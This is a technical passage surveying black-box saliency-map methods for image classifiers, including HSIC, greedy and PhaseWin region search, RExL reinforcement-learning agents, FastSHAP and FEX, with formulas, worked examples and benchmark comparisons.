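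A Sobol index is never negative, so a region that lowers the score looks just as salient as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues therefore tested a variant that takes its sign from an occlusion map. The variant did better than the unsigned version in most of the pointing-game tests, where photographs often contain several kinds of object, but worse on the deletion metric with all four models.

### HSIC attribution

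Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, avoid the separate masks for each cell. They switch all cells on or off independently, each with probability 1/2, and ask how strongly the score depends on the state of each cell. Their measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For p masks, the estimate for cell i is:

HSICᵢ = tr(K H L H) / (p − 1)²

K and L are tables with one entry for every pair of masks. An entry in K is 1 if cell i has the same state in both masks and 0 if not. An entry in L is close to 1 if the two masks' scores are similar and close to 0 if they are far apart. The matrix H centres the tables by subtracting row and column averages, and the trace, tr, then sums the products of matching entries. The result is large if masks that agree on cell i also tend to have similar scores.

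If L contained the product of the two scores instead of their similarity, HSIC would be proportional to the square of the visible-minus-hidden difference from the RISE example. With similarity, HSIC can also detect a cell that changes the spread of the scores but not their mean.

HSIC attribution uses the score from each forward pass to estimate the importance of every grid cell. Novello and colleagues cite theoretical results that give an error of the order of 1/√p after p passes, while Sobol indices need p(d + 2) passes for the same order of error, where d is the number of cells. On a 7 by 7 grid, Sobol indices therefore need 51 times as many passes. Danese and colleagues list HSIC's pass count as independent of image size when the patches keep a fixed size in pixels, while the counts for KernelSHAP and Sobol attribution grow with the image area.

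However, the guarantee concerns the absolute error, so a finer grid can still need more masks, as it does for RISE. Since RISE's error shrinks at the same rate, the evidence for any advantage over RISE has to come from experiments. Part of any advantage may come from Latin hypercube sampling, which Novello and colleagues use to spread each cell's values evenly over the masks.

They tested 764 and 1,536 passes on a 7 by 7 grid with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the results for ResNet50:

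| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 | 6.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 | 4.1 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.3 |
| HSIC, 764 passes | 0.106 | 0.470 | 1.0 |
| HSIC, 1,536 passes | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |

HSIC had the best deletion scores of the black-box methods on all four models, and RISE had the best insertion scores. Doubling the passes hardly changed the HSIC results. The Sobol scores match those reported by Fel and colleagues to the third decimal on every model, although the earlier test used twice as many photographs. Novello and colleagues probably copied them, which would mean that the Sobol and HSIC scores come from different sets of images.

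LIME and KernelSHAP perform worse than RISE on both measures, despite the theoretical advantage of regression. One possible reason for KernelSHAP is that its weighting favours masks that show only one or two cells, which give a classifier little to recognise.

Novello and colleagues explain the split between deletion and insertion results by the sharpness of the maps. When they varied the HSIC grid on MobileNetV2, finer grids improved deletion and coarser grids improved insertion. This also weakens the earlier comparison between Sobol attribution and RISE, because Sobol attribution used the finer grid. The pattern reversed on the object detector YOLOv4, where HSIC with 764 passes did worse on deletion than a version of RISE with 5,000 passes (0.088 against 0.074) but better on insertion (0.658 against 0.634). HSIC took 34 seconds and RISE took 155.

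HSIC can miss interactions that the total-order Sobol index would detect. Suppose the score is high only when exactly one of two regions is visible. Whether the first region is visible or hidden, the score is high half the time, so that region's HSIC value is zero. In a similar example from Novello and colleagues, the HSIC estimates for the two interacting inputs were below 0.00001, compared with 0.018 for an input that acts on its own.

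They recover such effects by computing HSIC for pairs of cells and subtracting the two individual values, which needs no further passes. In one photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch scored 8.2. They chose the demonstration photographs by hand and note that not every image has significant interactions.

### Estimating gradients from queries

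In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) use random noise instead of masks to estimate the gradient that a closed model does not provide. They add noise to n copies of the image, multiply each noise pattern by the resulting score and average the products, which takes n forward passes per gradient. The variance of the estimate grows with the number of pixels, so they confine the noise in each copy to a random block.

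## Greedy and adaptive search, one region at a time

The designs described so far fix every mask before the first forward pass. An adaptive search uses scores from earlier passes to choose what to hide or show next, so it can concentrate its passes on the parts of the image that affect the score. But each choice has to wait for the results of the previous one.

### Picking the next patch with a statistical model

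Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, made occlusion adaptive. Their grey patch can take eight sizes, from 50 to 150 pixels, and can sit at any pixel. A 224-pixel image allows 224 × 224 × 8 = 401,408 such patches, and they tested 200 per image. The search works as follows:

1. Cover a random patch and record the score drop.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the drops recorded so far. This statistical model assumes that patches of similar position and size have similar drops. For every untested patch, it gives a predicted drop and the uncertainty of that prediction.
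3. For every patch, calculate the expected improvement, the average amount by which its drop would beat the best one so far. This is high where the predicted drop is large or very uncertain.
4. Test the patch with the highest expected improvement and return to step 2.

After 200 steps, the predicted drops form the map, and the user doesn't have to guess a patch size. On 500 ImageNet photographs with the VGG16 classifier, the maps did better than occlusion on a fixed grid and about as well as gradient methods.

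The measure was the share of a map's total saliency that falls inside a box around the object. A map can score well by covering the whole dog even if the model uses only the face, so the score is weak evidence of what the model relied on. Expected improvement is designed to find the largest drop, not to measure all the others, so the map is probably least reliable away from its peak. The 200 tests also run strictly one after another.

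### Ranking the regions greedily

Later adaptive methods treat attribution as an ordering problem. They divide the image into n regions and look for the order of revealing them that raises the score as early as possible. Fifty regions have about 3 × 10^64 possible orders, which is too many to try. Greedy search builds a single order by adding the region that raises the score most at each step.

In the dog photograph, the first round shows each region alone. The head scores 0.56, the body 0.22, the grass 0.05 and the wall 0.04, so the head comes first. The second round adds each of the other three to the head and gives 0.86 with the body, 0.62 with the grass and 0.58 with the wall. The body comes second. The third round compares the grass (0.92) with the wall (0.85), and the wall is left for last. The search has scored 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 sets. In general:

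sets scored = n(n + 1)/2

Showing regions is not always enough to rank them. In the photograph of two dogs on a lawn, if one dog is enough for the full score of 0.90, the search cannot tell the second dog from the lawn once it has added the first. If the model needs both, every region scores 0 on its own and even the first choice is arbitrary. Many searches therefore also score the complement, the image with the chosen regions hidden. With f(S) for the score when only the regions in S are visible, the two-sided objective is:

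F(S) = f(S) + f(all regions) − f(all regions except S)

Under either rule, each dog now adds 0.90 and the lawn adds 0, so both dogs come before the lawn. But scoring each set now takes two forward passes.

| Regions | Sets scored | Passes with complements | Sequential rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,275 | 2,550 | 50 |
| 64 | 2,080 | 4,160 | 64 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10,100 | 100 |

Doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the passes but only doubles the rounds. On a processor that holds 64 images at once, the two-sided search over 50 regions needs 68 batches, some only partly full, while a method with 2,550 masks fixed in advance would need 40. Waiting for each round to finish therefore less than doubles the running time on one processor. With enough processors to run all the available passes at once, the fixed masks would take one step and the greedy search would take 50.

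A user who wants only the k most important regions can stop early, after kn − k(k − 1)/2 sets. For the top 10 of 50 regions, that is 455 sets in 10 rounds.

### LiMA builds the order from both ends

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, describe a greedy search named LiMA. Its objective is a weighted sum of four terms:

| Term | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The visible regions produce features similar to the target's | 20 |
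| Collaboration | The image without these regions produces dissimilar features | 5 |
| Confidence | The model's probabilities concentrate on few classes | 0.05 |
| Effectiveness | The regions in the set differ from one another | 0.01 |

The first two terms correspond to the two halves of F, except that they compare feature vectors instead of class scores. LiMA therefore needs a model that returns such vectors. CLIP, which matches images with text, returns them as its normal output, but LiMA can't be used with a service that returns only class scores.

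To use fewer passes, LiMA fills the order from both ends. A forward step scores all the remaining regions and puts the best one next in the order. The eight regions with the lowest scores become candidates for the back. A backward step scores each candidate together with the regions already at the back, and adds the one that gives the lowest value. For 49 regions, this takes 805 set evaluations instead of 1,225.

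Chen and colleagues give the corresponding limits as 1,660 and 2,500 passes. Both figures are 50 more than twice the number of sets, which would fit one extra pass for each region and one for the intact image. They measured a speed-up of 1.6 times over plain greedy search. The number of rounds does not fall, because the 25 forward and 24 backward steps must still alternate. Fixing the back of the order early is also risky, because a region that helps only in combination with others can look worthless at the start, and LiMA never changes its place afterwards.

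An order alone does not show how much more important one region is than the next. LiMA gives the first region a base value and each later region the value of its predecessor minus the size of the change it caused in the first two terms. A region that causes a large change therefore gets a value far below its predecessor's. In the dog photograph, the changes in F are 0.52 for the body, 0.10 for the grass and 0 for the wall. With a base value of 1 for the head, the body gets 0.48 and the grass and wall 0.38 each, so the body looks almost as unimportant as the background. The deletion and insertion scores do not reveal this problem because the order is right.

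### PhaseWin rescores fewer regions

Most of the work in greedy search goes into rescoring regions that have little chance of coming next. PhaseWin avoids much of it by remembering earlier results. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, introduced it for object detection, and Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, extended it to classification and image captions and replaced the theory. The search proceeds in phases:

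1. Scan all the remaining regions, calculate how much each would add to F, and store these gains.
2. Add the region with the largest gain, the anchor, to the order. Its gain becomes the reference for the phase.
3. Sort the other regions by two thresholds, each a fixed fraction of the reference. Regions above the upper threshold enter a pool, regions below the lower one drop out, and those in between wait for the next phase.
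4. Put the best regions from the pool into a window of, say, 16. Recalculate the gain only for the most promising of them, then accept or postpone them and refill the window.
5. If a recalculated gain falls below a set fraction of the reference, end the phase and return to step 1.

For the dog photograph, suppose the thresholds are 30% and 5% of the reference. The scan gives gains of 1.14 for the head, 0.45 for the body, 0.08 for the grass and 0.00 for the wall. The head becomes the anchor, so the thresholds are 0.34 and 0.06. The body enters the pool, the grass is left for the next phase, and the wall is dropped and ranked last. With the head visible, the body's gain is 0.52, so it ranks second. Only the grass is left to score in the next phase. This gives the same order as before, but with six sets scored instead of ten.

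Gu and colleagues tested PhaseWin on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 had classified correctly, with 50 regions requested per image:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.262 | 1,536 |
| Greedy | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |

PhaseWin keeps 97% of greedy search's insertion score with half the passes. Plain greedy search does far better than HSIC with a similar number of passes, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Greedy search optimises nearly the same quantity that the insertion score measures. The evaluation also revealed whole regions, so the pixel maps from RISE and HSIC first had to be converted into region scores.

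The 1,736 passes are fewer than the 2,550 that two-sided greedy search should need for 50 regions. Gu and colleagues do not explain the figure, but it would fit images with about 41 regions, since 41 × 42 = 1,722. Segmentation algorithms often return fewer regions than the user requests. In the caption tests, greedy search with 64 requested regions took 4,169 passes on one model and 2,932 on another, and the paper attributes the difference to the segmentation. On COCO photographs, greedy search took 2,549 passes, almost exactly the expected 2,550, so the segmentation evidently returned nearly all 50 regions.

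The loss is larger when the model has misclassified the image and the user wants evidence for the correct class. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the insertion score in this setting was 0.483 for greedy search and 0.429 for PhaseWin. Over 27,000 comparisons on three classifiers, PhaseWin's insertion score was 0.041 lower on average, but it was more than 0.10 lower on 13% of the images. Gu and colleagues attribute these larger losses to segmentation that is too fine for the images. Coarser regions close the gap in the three cases they present, but three cases are too few to establish how often this works.

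### More regions for object detection

The next results are for Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects described in words. Each cell gives the insertion score and, in brackets, the number of passes.

| Dataset | Greedy, 50 regions | PhaseWin, 50 regions | Greedy, 100 regions | PhaseWin, 100 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.520 (2,549) | 0.479 (537) | 0.546 (10,100) | 0.514 (2,853) |
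| RefCOCO | 0.728 (2,291) | 0.701 (630) | 0.742 (10,100) | 0.738 (3,383) |
| LVIS, rare objects | 0.341 (2,545) | 0.307 (466) | 0.370 (10,100) | 0.336 (2,727) |

With 100 regions, PhaseWin needs about a third as many passes as greedy search, or slightly fewer. On COCO and LVIS, however, plain greedy search with 50 regions scored slightly higher than PhaseWin with 100 and used fewer passes, so it is another option for a user with a budget of around 2,800 passes. PhaseWin has a clearer advantage at 50 regions, where it needs only a fifth as many passes as greedy search on COCO and also beat the detection version of RISE, which scored 0.441 with 5,000 passes.

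When Gu and colleagues doubled the number of regions on COCO, PhaseWin needed more than five times as many passes, while greedy search needed only four times as many. PhaseWin's increase was larger because they also doubled its window to 32 and tightened its exit rule. In a separate test with fixed settings, the number of passes grew almost in proportion to the number of regions, from 537 at 50 regions to 707 at 64 and 1,193 at 100. However, the 100-region scores in the table come from settings that required 2.4 times as many passes.

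The saving also depends on the model. With Florence-2, another detection model, PhaseWin needed 2,184 passes on COCO against 2,548 for greedy search, a reduction of only 14%. Image regions tend to become more useful to Florence-2 as others appear, so a gain stored early in the phase predicts the later gain poorly.

Gu and colleagues measure efficiency in passes, which probably overstates the speed-up for a single image. If the search recalculates only the top candidate, it still has to process almost all regions one after another. The number of rounds stays close to n, and most rounds contain just two passes, too few to make full use of a graphics processor.

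### The dispute over submodularity

Greedy search has a well-known theoretical guarantee, but only for objectives with diminishing returns, a property formally called submodularity. For any set A inside a larger set B, and any region i outside both, it requires:

F(A with i) − F(A) ≥ F(B with i) − F(B)

If the objective is submodular and adding a region never lowers it, the first k regions that greedy search picks achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of k regions. In 2025, Gu and colleagues treated the two-sided objective as approximately submodular and claimed almost the same guarantee for PhaseWin. An earlier version of LiMA also presented attribution as a submodular problem, but in the current version Chen and colleagues state that they do not assume submodularity.

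In 2026, Gu and colleagues proved that the two-sided objective cannot be submodular, except in the trivial case where each region adds the same amount no matter when it is added. The proof uses the fact that, for any set S, F(S) and F(all regions except S) add up to 2f(all regions). A region therefore adds as much when it is added first as when it is added last. Submodularity requires that a region's gain never increase as more regions are added before it. Since the first and last gains are equal, the gain could never decrease either.

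In the dog photograph, for example, the head adds 1.14 to F if it appears first or last, but 1.21 if it appears right after the body. The proof applies when both halves of F have equal weight, as in the PhaseWin experiments, so it does not cover LiMA's weights of 20 and 5. The one-sided score f has the same problem. With a model that needs both dogs, the first dog adds nothing to f and the second adds 0.90.

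This affects speed as well as guarantees. Lazy greedy, an older shortcut, treats each region's stored gain as an upper limit and rescores the region only if that limit beats the best current candidate. If gains can rise, the stored value is not an upper limit, and lazy greedy may skip the best region. In 2025, Gu and colleagues put its speed-up at about 1.3 times, compared with 5 to 10 times for PhaseWin.

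The new PhaseWin theory replaces submodularity with other assumptions. It supposes that the regions form q blocks, such as all the pieces of the dog's head. The first region from a block adds a lot, and further regions from the same block add very little, always less than any new block would. The value of the blocks themselves must be submodular, and no region may lower F. Each phase then opens a new block, so there are at most q + 1 phases, and the total number of evaluations is at most proportional to:

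(q + 1) · n · (w + 1)

Here w is the number of recalculations per window. The cost is linear in n if q and w stay fixed as the regions become finer. The quality guarantees also assume that the search does not drop every region of a block before the block has opened, and that F stays within fixed linear bounds of f.

The block assumption conflicts with the symmetry that Gu and colleagues use in their own proof. Suppose that the left and right halves of the dog's head form one block. Under the block assumption, the right half adds a lot if it appears first and very little if it appears last, when the left half is already visible, but symmetry requires these two gains to be equal. The assumption can therefore hold for the two-sided objective only if every block is a single region, in which case q equals n and the bound grows with n², like the cost of greedy search. The theorem therefore does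 not explain the nearly linear growth measured on COCO, although it could still apply to a search that scores only the visible regions.

### Starting from a good set

The first rounds of greedy search take the most computation because they have the most candidates, and a poor choice in these rounds harms the result most. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* replaces them with a different search for a good starting set and describes two versions.

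CoPAIR merges neighbouring regions into a few coarse groups. It scores each group alone, then scores pairs of the best groups, and normally starts from the best pair, or from a single group if that scores nearly as well. TRACE draws random masks that each show exactly k regions. It keeps the highest-scoring masks, makes their regions more likely in the next draw, and repeats. The model can score all the masks from one draw in the same batch. Both then rank the regions in the chosen set, keep the fewest top-ranked regions that reach 80% of the set's score, and use greedy search or PhaseWin for the rest.

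These are the results for correctly classified ImageNet photographs with 64 regions. The passes include the search for the starting set.

| Search | Insertion, CLIP RN101 | Passes | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.668 | 4,080 | 0.841 | 4,080 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 3,390 | 0.839 | 3,650 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 3,580 | 0.848 | 3,730 |
| PhaseWin | 0.569 | 1,790 | 0.804 | 1,750 |
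| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 0.669 | 1,670 | 0.815 | 1,490 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.638 | 1,760 | 0.821 | 1,520 |

A good starting point reduces the number of passes in greedy search by 9% to 17% and usually improves insertion slightly. The effect is much larger for PhaseWin on CLIP RN101, where CoPAIR raises PhaseWin's insertion score to that of full greedy search with 41% of the computation. Deletion scores get worse, however, rising on ResNet-101 from 0.130 for greedy search to 0.142 with TRACE. This is probably because TRACE chooses masks only by the score of the visible regions and ignores the complement.

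A user who needs one compact set of regions and no full order can stop after TRACE. That user has to fix k in advance, so the choice of k matters. The random draws make the result vary slightly from run to run, and with few regions the starting search can take more computation than it saves. Like the other searches here, TRACE starts over on each new image, whereas a trained agent can reuse what it learned on earlier ones.

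## Training an agent to choose the regions

Greedy search scores 1,225 sets of cells for every new image to rank the 49 cells of a 7 by 7 grid. An agent that has learned from other images which cell to hide next can skip these comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues built RExL on this idea using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that lead to a higher total. Like RExL, *RL-CAM* is trained by reinforcement learning and uses only the classifier's output probabilities.

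### How RExL works

RExL starts from the intact image and hides one cell at a time, for 49 steps. Reinforcement learning describes such a task by three elements:

| Element | In RExL |
|---|---|
| State | The image with random noise in the cells hidden so far |
| Action | Choosing one of the 49 cells to hide next |
| Reward | Minus the base model's probability for the class after this step |

If the probability is 0.30 after a step, the reward is −0.30. The agent is trained to maximise the sum of all 49 rewards, which is highest when the probability falls early and stays low. Dividing this sum by 49 and dropping the minus sign gives the average probability during the removal, which is nearly the deletion score. RExL is therefore trained on almost the same quantity that is later used to evaluate it.

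Because the whole sum of rewards counts, the agent can learn to take a step that doesn't lower the probability immediately. In the photograph of two dogs on a lawn, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.90 as long as at least one dog is visible. Hiding any one region first leaves the probability at 0.90, so a search that looks only one step ahead scores a dog and the lawn equally. Hiding both dogs and then the lawn gives rewards of −0.90, 0 and 0, for a total of −0.90. Hiding the lawn first gives −0.90, −0.90 and 0, for a worse total of −1.80.

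The agent consists of a ResNet50 that turns the masked image into a list of features, and a small network with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. The small network outputs a probability for each of the 49 cells. Only the small network is trained.

Training uses an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses cells and the critic estimates the total reward still to come from the current state. Suppose the critic estimates −20 for the rest of the episode, but the total turns out to be −15 after the actor hides the dog's head. The difference of 5 is called the advantage. Because it is positive, training makes the actor more likely to choose that cell in similar states, whereas a negative advantage would make the choice less likely. The algorithm, ACER, also learns again from stored episodes, so it needs fewer new ones.

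### Turning the steps into a map

After training, the agent hides the cells of a new image in the order it has learned to prefer, and RExL records the drop in probability at each step. It could simply give each cell its own drop. In the two-dog photograph, however, the first dog would then get 0 and the second 0.90. RExL therefore passes some of the credit for later drops back to earlier steps. With δᵢ for the drop at step i and T for the last step, the weight of the cell hidden at step t is:

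weight = δₜ + λ·δₜ₊₁ + λ²·δₜ₊₂ + … + λ^(T−t)·δ_T

The factor λ lies between 0 and 1. The paper's formula has δₜ in every term of the sum, where it should have δᵢ. As printed, the formula would multiply each cell's own drop by a constant and pass no credit back, which contradicts the paper's explanation.

Suppose that the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.85, 0.30 and 0.25 as the agent hides three cells.

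| Step | Drop | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 0.5 | Weight, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

RExL then scales the weights to add up to 1 and smooths the map. With λ = 1, both dogs in the other photograph get 0.90 before scaling and the lawn gets 0, as desired.

The same setting can also give weight to cells that contributed nothing. With λ = 1, the intermediate probabilities cancel, and each weight is the probability just before the step minus the final probability. As long as the probability never rises, the map ranks the cells in the order in which the agent hid them, regardless of what each one contributed. If the first cell in the table is a patch of sky that the agent chose by mistake, the map still ranks it as the most important part of the image.

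Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of λ on the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset with 20 classes of object, using ResNet50 as the base model:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| RExL, λ = 0 | 0.290 | 0.785 |
| RExL, λ = 0.7 | 0.266 | 0.769 |
| RExL, λ = 0.8 | 0.260 | 0.765 |
| RExL, λ = 1 | 0.243 | 0.755 |
| RISE | 0.290 | 0.782 |

With λ = 0, RExL performs almost exactly like RISE. Raising λ improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score, probably because the map then follows the order the agent learned for deletion. Agarwal and colleagues used λ = 1 for their main results because it gave the best deletion score.

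### Results against RISE

These are the results for one agent per dataset:

| Dataset and base model | Deletion, RExL | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, RExL | Insertion, RISE | Seconds, RExL | Seconds, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.243 | 0.290 | 0.755 | 0.782 | 1.53 | 8.37 |
| COCO, ResNet50 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.678 | 0.701 | 1.52 | 8.39 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.122 | 0.108 | 0.529 | 0.727 | 1.87 | 8.85 |
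| VOC, VGG16 | 0.342 | 0.275 | 0.755 | 0.764 | 1.75 | 20.41 |
| COCO, VGG16 | 0.284 | 0.240 | 0.592 | 0.631 | 1.80 | 20.40 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.130 | 0.098 | 0.464 | 0.666 | 1.87 | 14.62 |

RExL is faster than RISE in every test, but it beats RISE on deletion only for ResNet50 on VOC and COCO, and never on insertion. The insertion gap is largest on ImageNet, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the dataset's many similar classes, such as dog breeds. Hiding part of a dog's face may make the classifier confuse the breed with others, but showing only that part does not let it recognise the breed.

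Too little training may also contribute. Ten million steps amount to about 204,000 episodes, so the agent trains on at most one in six of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, or about 200 per class.

With VGG16 as the base model, RExL did worse than RISE on both measures and all three datasets. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that because VGG16 is the weaker classifier, the agent is not always rewarded for the right choice. Another possible reason is that, on VOC, the fixed ResNet50 inside the agent seems to be the same network as the ResNet50 under study, since both come from the same source. If so, the agent has access to the base model's internal features, which a user of a closed model would not have. The VGG16 results would then be the better guide for anyone with only black-box access.

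### Agents for a dataset, a class or a single image

A dataset agent handles all classes, so it receives the class to explain as an extra input. A class agent trains only on images of one class. On VOC, replacing the dataset agent with 20 class agents improved deletion from 0.243 to 0.216 for ResNet50 and from 0.342 to 0.292 for VGG16. Insertion rose to about 0.78 for both, which is slightly better than RISE for VGG16 and slightly worse for ResNet50.

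On ImageNet, Agarwal and colleagues trained class agents only for the ten classes that the base model recognised best. For ResNet50, the class agents' deletion score was 0.111, compared with 0.149 for RISE on the same classes (lower is better). The class agents therefore did better than RISE, whereas the dataset agent did worse. This advantage may not extend to the other 990 classes, where the classifier is less accurate.

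An image agent trains only on the image it has to explain. Agarwal and colleagues show a few of the resulting maps and consider them better than those of the other methods, but they did not test image agents on a whole dataset because the training takes too long. An image agent also loses the advantage of learning once and reusing the result, since it starts over with each image, like the searches in the previous section.

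### The cost of training

Making a map with RExL takes 50 forward passes through the base model, one for the intact image and one per step. The expensive part is the training, since each step needs a pass to compute the reward. A dataset agent trains for 10 million steps and a class agent for 2 million. Compared with another method, the training pays for itself after this many maps:

maps to break even = training passes / (passes per map of the other method − 50)

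| Agents | Training passes | Compared with | Maps to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset agent | 10 million | RISE, 8,000 masks | about 1,260 |
| 20 class agents, for VOC | 40 million | RISE, 8,000 masks | about 5,030 |
| 1,000 class agents, for ImageNet | 2 billion | RISE, 8,000 masks | about 252,000 |
| One dataset agent | 10 million | HSIC, 1,536 masks | about 6,730 |

RExL never makes up for the computation spent on training when compared with plain occlusion. Covering the 49 cells of the same grid one at a time also takes 50 passes, needs no training and can run in a single round. RExL is therefore preferable to occlusion only if it produces better maps, as it might when two objects can each support the score alone. Agarwal and colleagues did not include occlusion in their comparison.

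The agent also needs retraining for every new base model. A company that updates its classifier every month would have to make 1,260 maps a month before the training saved any passes compared with RISE. For explaining a few dozen surprising predictions, a method that needs no training would be better.

RExL takes longer to break even when we count time instead of passes. On VOC with ResNet50, it uses 160 times fewer passes than RISE but is only 5.5 times faster, probably because its steps must run one after another and each step also runs the agent's own network.

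The timings for VGG16 fit this explanation. On VOC, RISE took more than twice as long with VGG16 as with ResNet50, while RExL took only 14% longer, so RExL probably spends most of its time on something other than running the base model.

If training ran at the same 31 milliseconds per step, 10 million steps would take about 3.6 days. The agent saves 6.8 seconds per map compared with RISE, so it would have to produce about 46,000 maps to make up the training time. This estimate is rough because processing several images in parallel would shorten training, while the agent's learning updates would lengthen it.

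### FastSHAP

RExL still queries the base model while it makes a map. Other trained explainers query the base model only during training, then produce the whole map in one pass through their own network. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains such a network to output Shapley values.

FastSHAP uses the same equation as KernelSHAP, in which the weights of the visible regions should add up to the rise in score over the fully masked image. KernelSHAP fits a new set of weights to many masks of one image. FastSHAP trains one network on a few masks from each of many images:

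1. Pick a training image, a class and a random mask, drawn in proportion to KernelSHAP's weighting.
2. Let the network predict a weight for every region from the intact image.
3. Add up the weights of the visible regions and compare the sum with the actual rise in score.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference.

If the grass and wall in the dog photograph are merged into one background region, the network might initially predict weights of 0.50 for the head, 0.30 for the body and 0.05 for the background. A mask that shows the head and body raises the score by 0.84, but their predicted weights add up to 0.80, so training raises both weights. A mask that shows the body and background raises the score by 0.28, but their predicted weights add up to 0.35, so training lowers both. Over repeated corrections, the head's weight rises towards its exact Shapley value of 0.582 and the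 body's falls towards 0.237.

Jethani and colleagues proved that the best possible solution gives the exact Shapley values, provided there is enough data, the network is flexible enough and the weights add up to the right total. Training the network requires no correct maps. In tests on tables of census, company and news data, KernelSHAP took 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to become as accurate as FastSHAP, and a faster sampling method took 200 to 500.

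For the scores in step 3, FastSHAP normally uses a surrogate, a second network trained to predict the base model's output on the intact image from a masked version. The surrogate thus learns to estimate the average output over all images that match the visible part. This avoids the artefacts of a grey or black fill, because the surrogate is trained on masked images and the base model never has to process one.

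The surrogate also lets FastSHAP query the base model only once per image, if the user stores the outputs. Jethani and colleagues tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 9,469 training and 1,963 validation images. This dataset requires about 11,400 passes through the base model, fewer than RISE needs for two maps. The remaining computation runs on the user's own networks.

| Method, on Imagenette | Exclusion | Inclusion | Training (minutes) | 1,000 maps (minutes) |
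|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 146 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.68 | 0.77 | none | 1,090 |
| KernelSHAP with surrogate | 0.61 | 0.82 | 73 | 586 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.74 | none | 0.30 |

Exclusion and inclusion resemble the deletion and insertion scores, but they measure how often an evaluation model, trained on masked images, still predicts the base model's original label. FastSHAP had the best exclusion score, and only KernelSHAP with the surrogate had a better inclusion score. Including training, FastSHAP takes less total time than plain KernelSHAP after about 135 maps. The test did not include RISE.

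### An explainer trained by policy gradient

*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) also uses reinforcement learning. The network in its method, FEX, takes the intact image as input and assigns each patch a probability of staying visible, rather than building the mask step by step. These probabilities form the saliency map.

During training, FEX draws five masks per image from the probabilities and runs the base model on each. The reward for a mask is the model's score divided by the number of visible patches. In the dog photograph, showing only the head gives a reward of 0.56, showing the head and body gives 0.86/2 = 0.43, and showing the whole image gives 0.90/4, or about 0.23. If a mask's reward is higher than the network predicted for that image, training makes that mask more likely. This is a policy-gradient method, because it adjusts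 the probabilities of actions directly. Another rule limits how much the probabilities can change in one update.

Pan and colleagues derive this reward from an ideal map, the average of all possible masks weighted by their rewards. For the dog photograph, that average is 0.79 for the head, 0.55 for the body, 0.42 for the grass and 0.40 for the wall. But training does not lead to this map, because it maximizes the expected reward, which is highest if the network always draws the single best mask. That would give the head a value of 1 and everything else 0. The network probably stays well short of this extreme, because it is trained briefly and must handle all images, but it still learns something closer to a choice of the most efficient patches than to the weighted average.

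An additional term in the training objective makes patches more visible for classes to which the base model assigns a high probability. Without this term, a single map could not distinguish a golden retriever from a Siamese cat in the same photograph.

Training on the 1.3 million ImageNet images took about 5 hours on one A100 graphics processor. With five masks per image, this implies at least 6.5 million passes through the base model, a little less than for a RExL dataset agent. Pan and colleagues tested the method on a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They removed patches in the order of the map and measured the area under the curve of the model's accuracy:

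| Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) | Seconds for 1,000 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million training images | 0.322 | 0.730 | 7.0 |
| FEX, 50,000 training images | 0.357 | 0.689 | 7.0 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 training images | 0.459 | 0.708 | 11.6 |
| RISE, 100 masks | 0.504 | 0.723 | 260 |
| Random order | 0.635 | 0.579 | – |

The comparison with RISE favours FEX on map quality because RISE had only 100 masks, which produces noisy maps. With 8,000 masks, RISE would produce better maps but take about 80 times as long, so FEX would be about 3,000 times faster instead of 37. FastSHAP had far fewer training images than the full version of FEX. When each was trained on 50,000 images, FEX was better when the most important patches were removed first, and FastSHAP was better when the least important were removed first.

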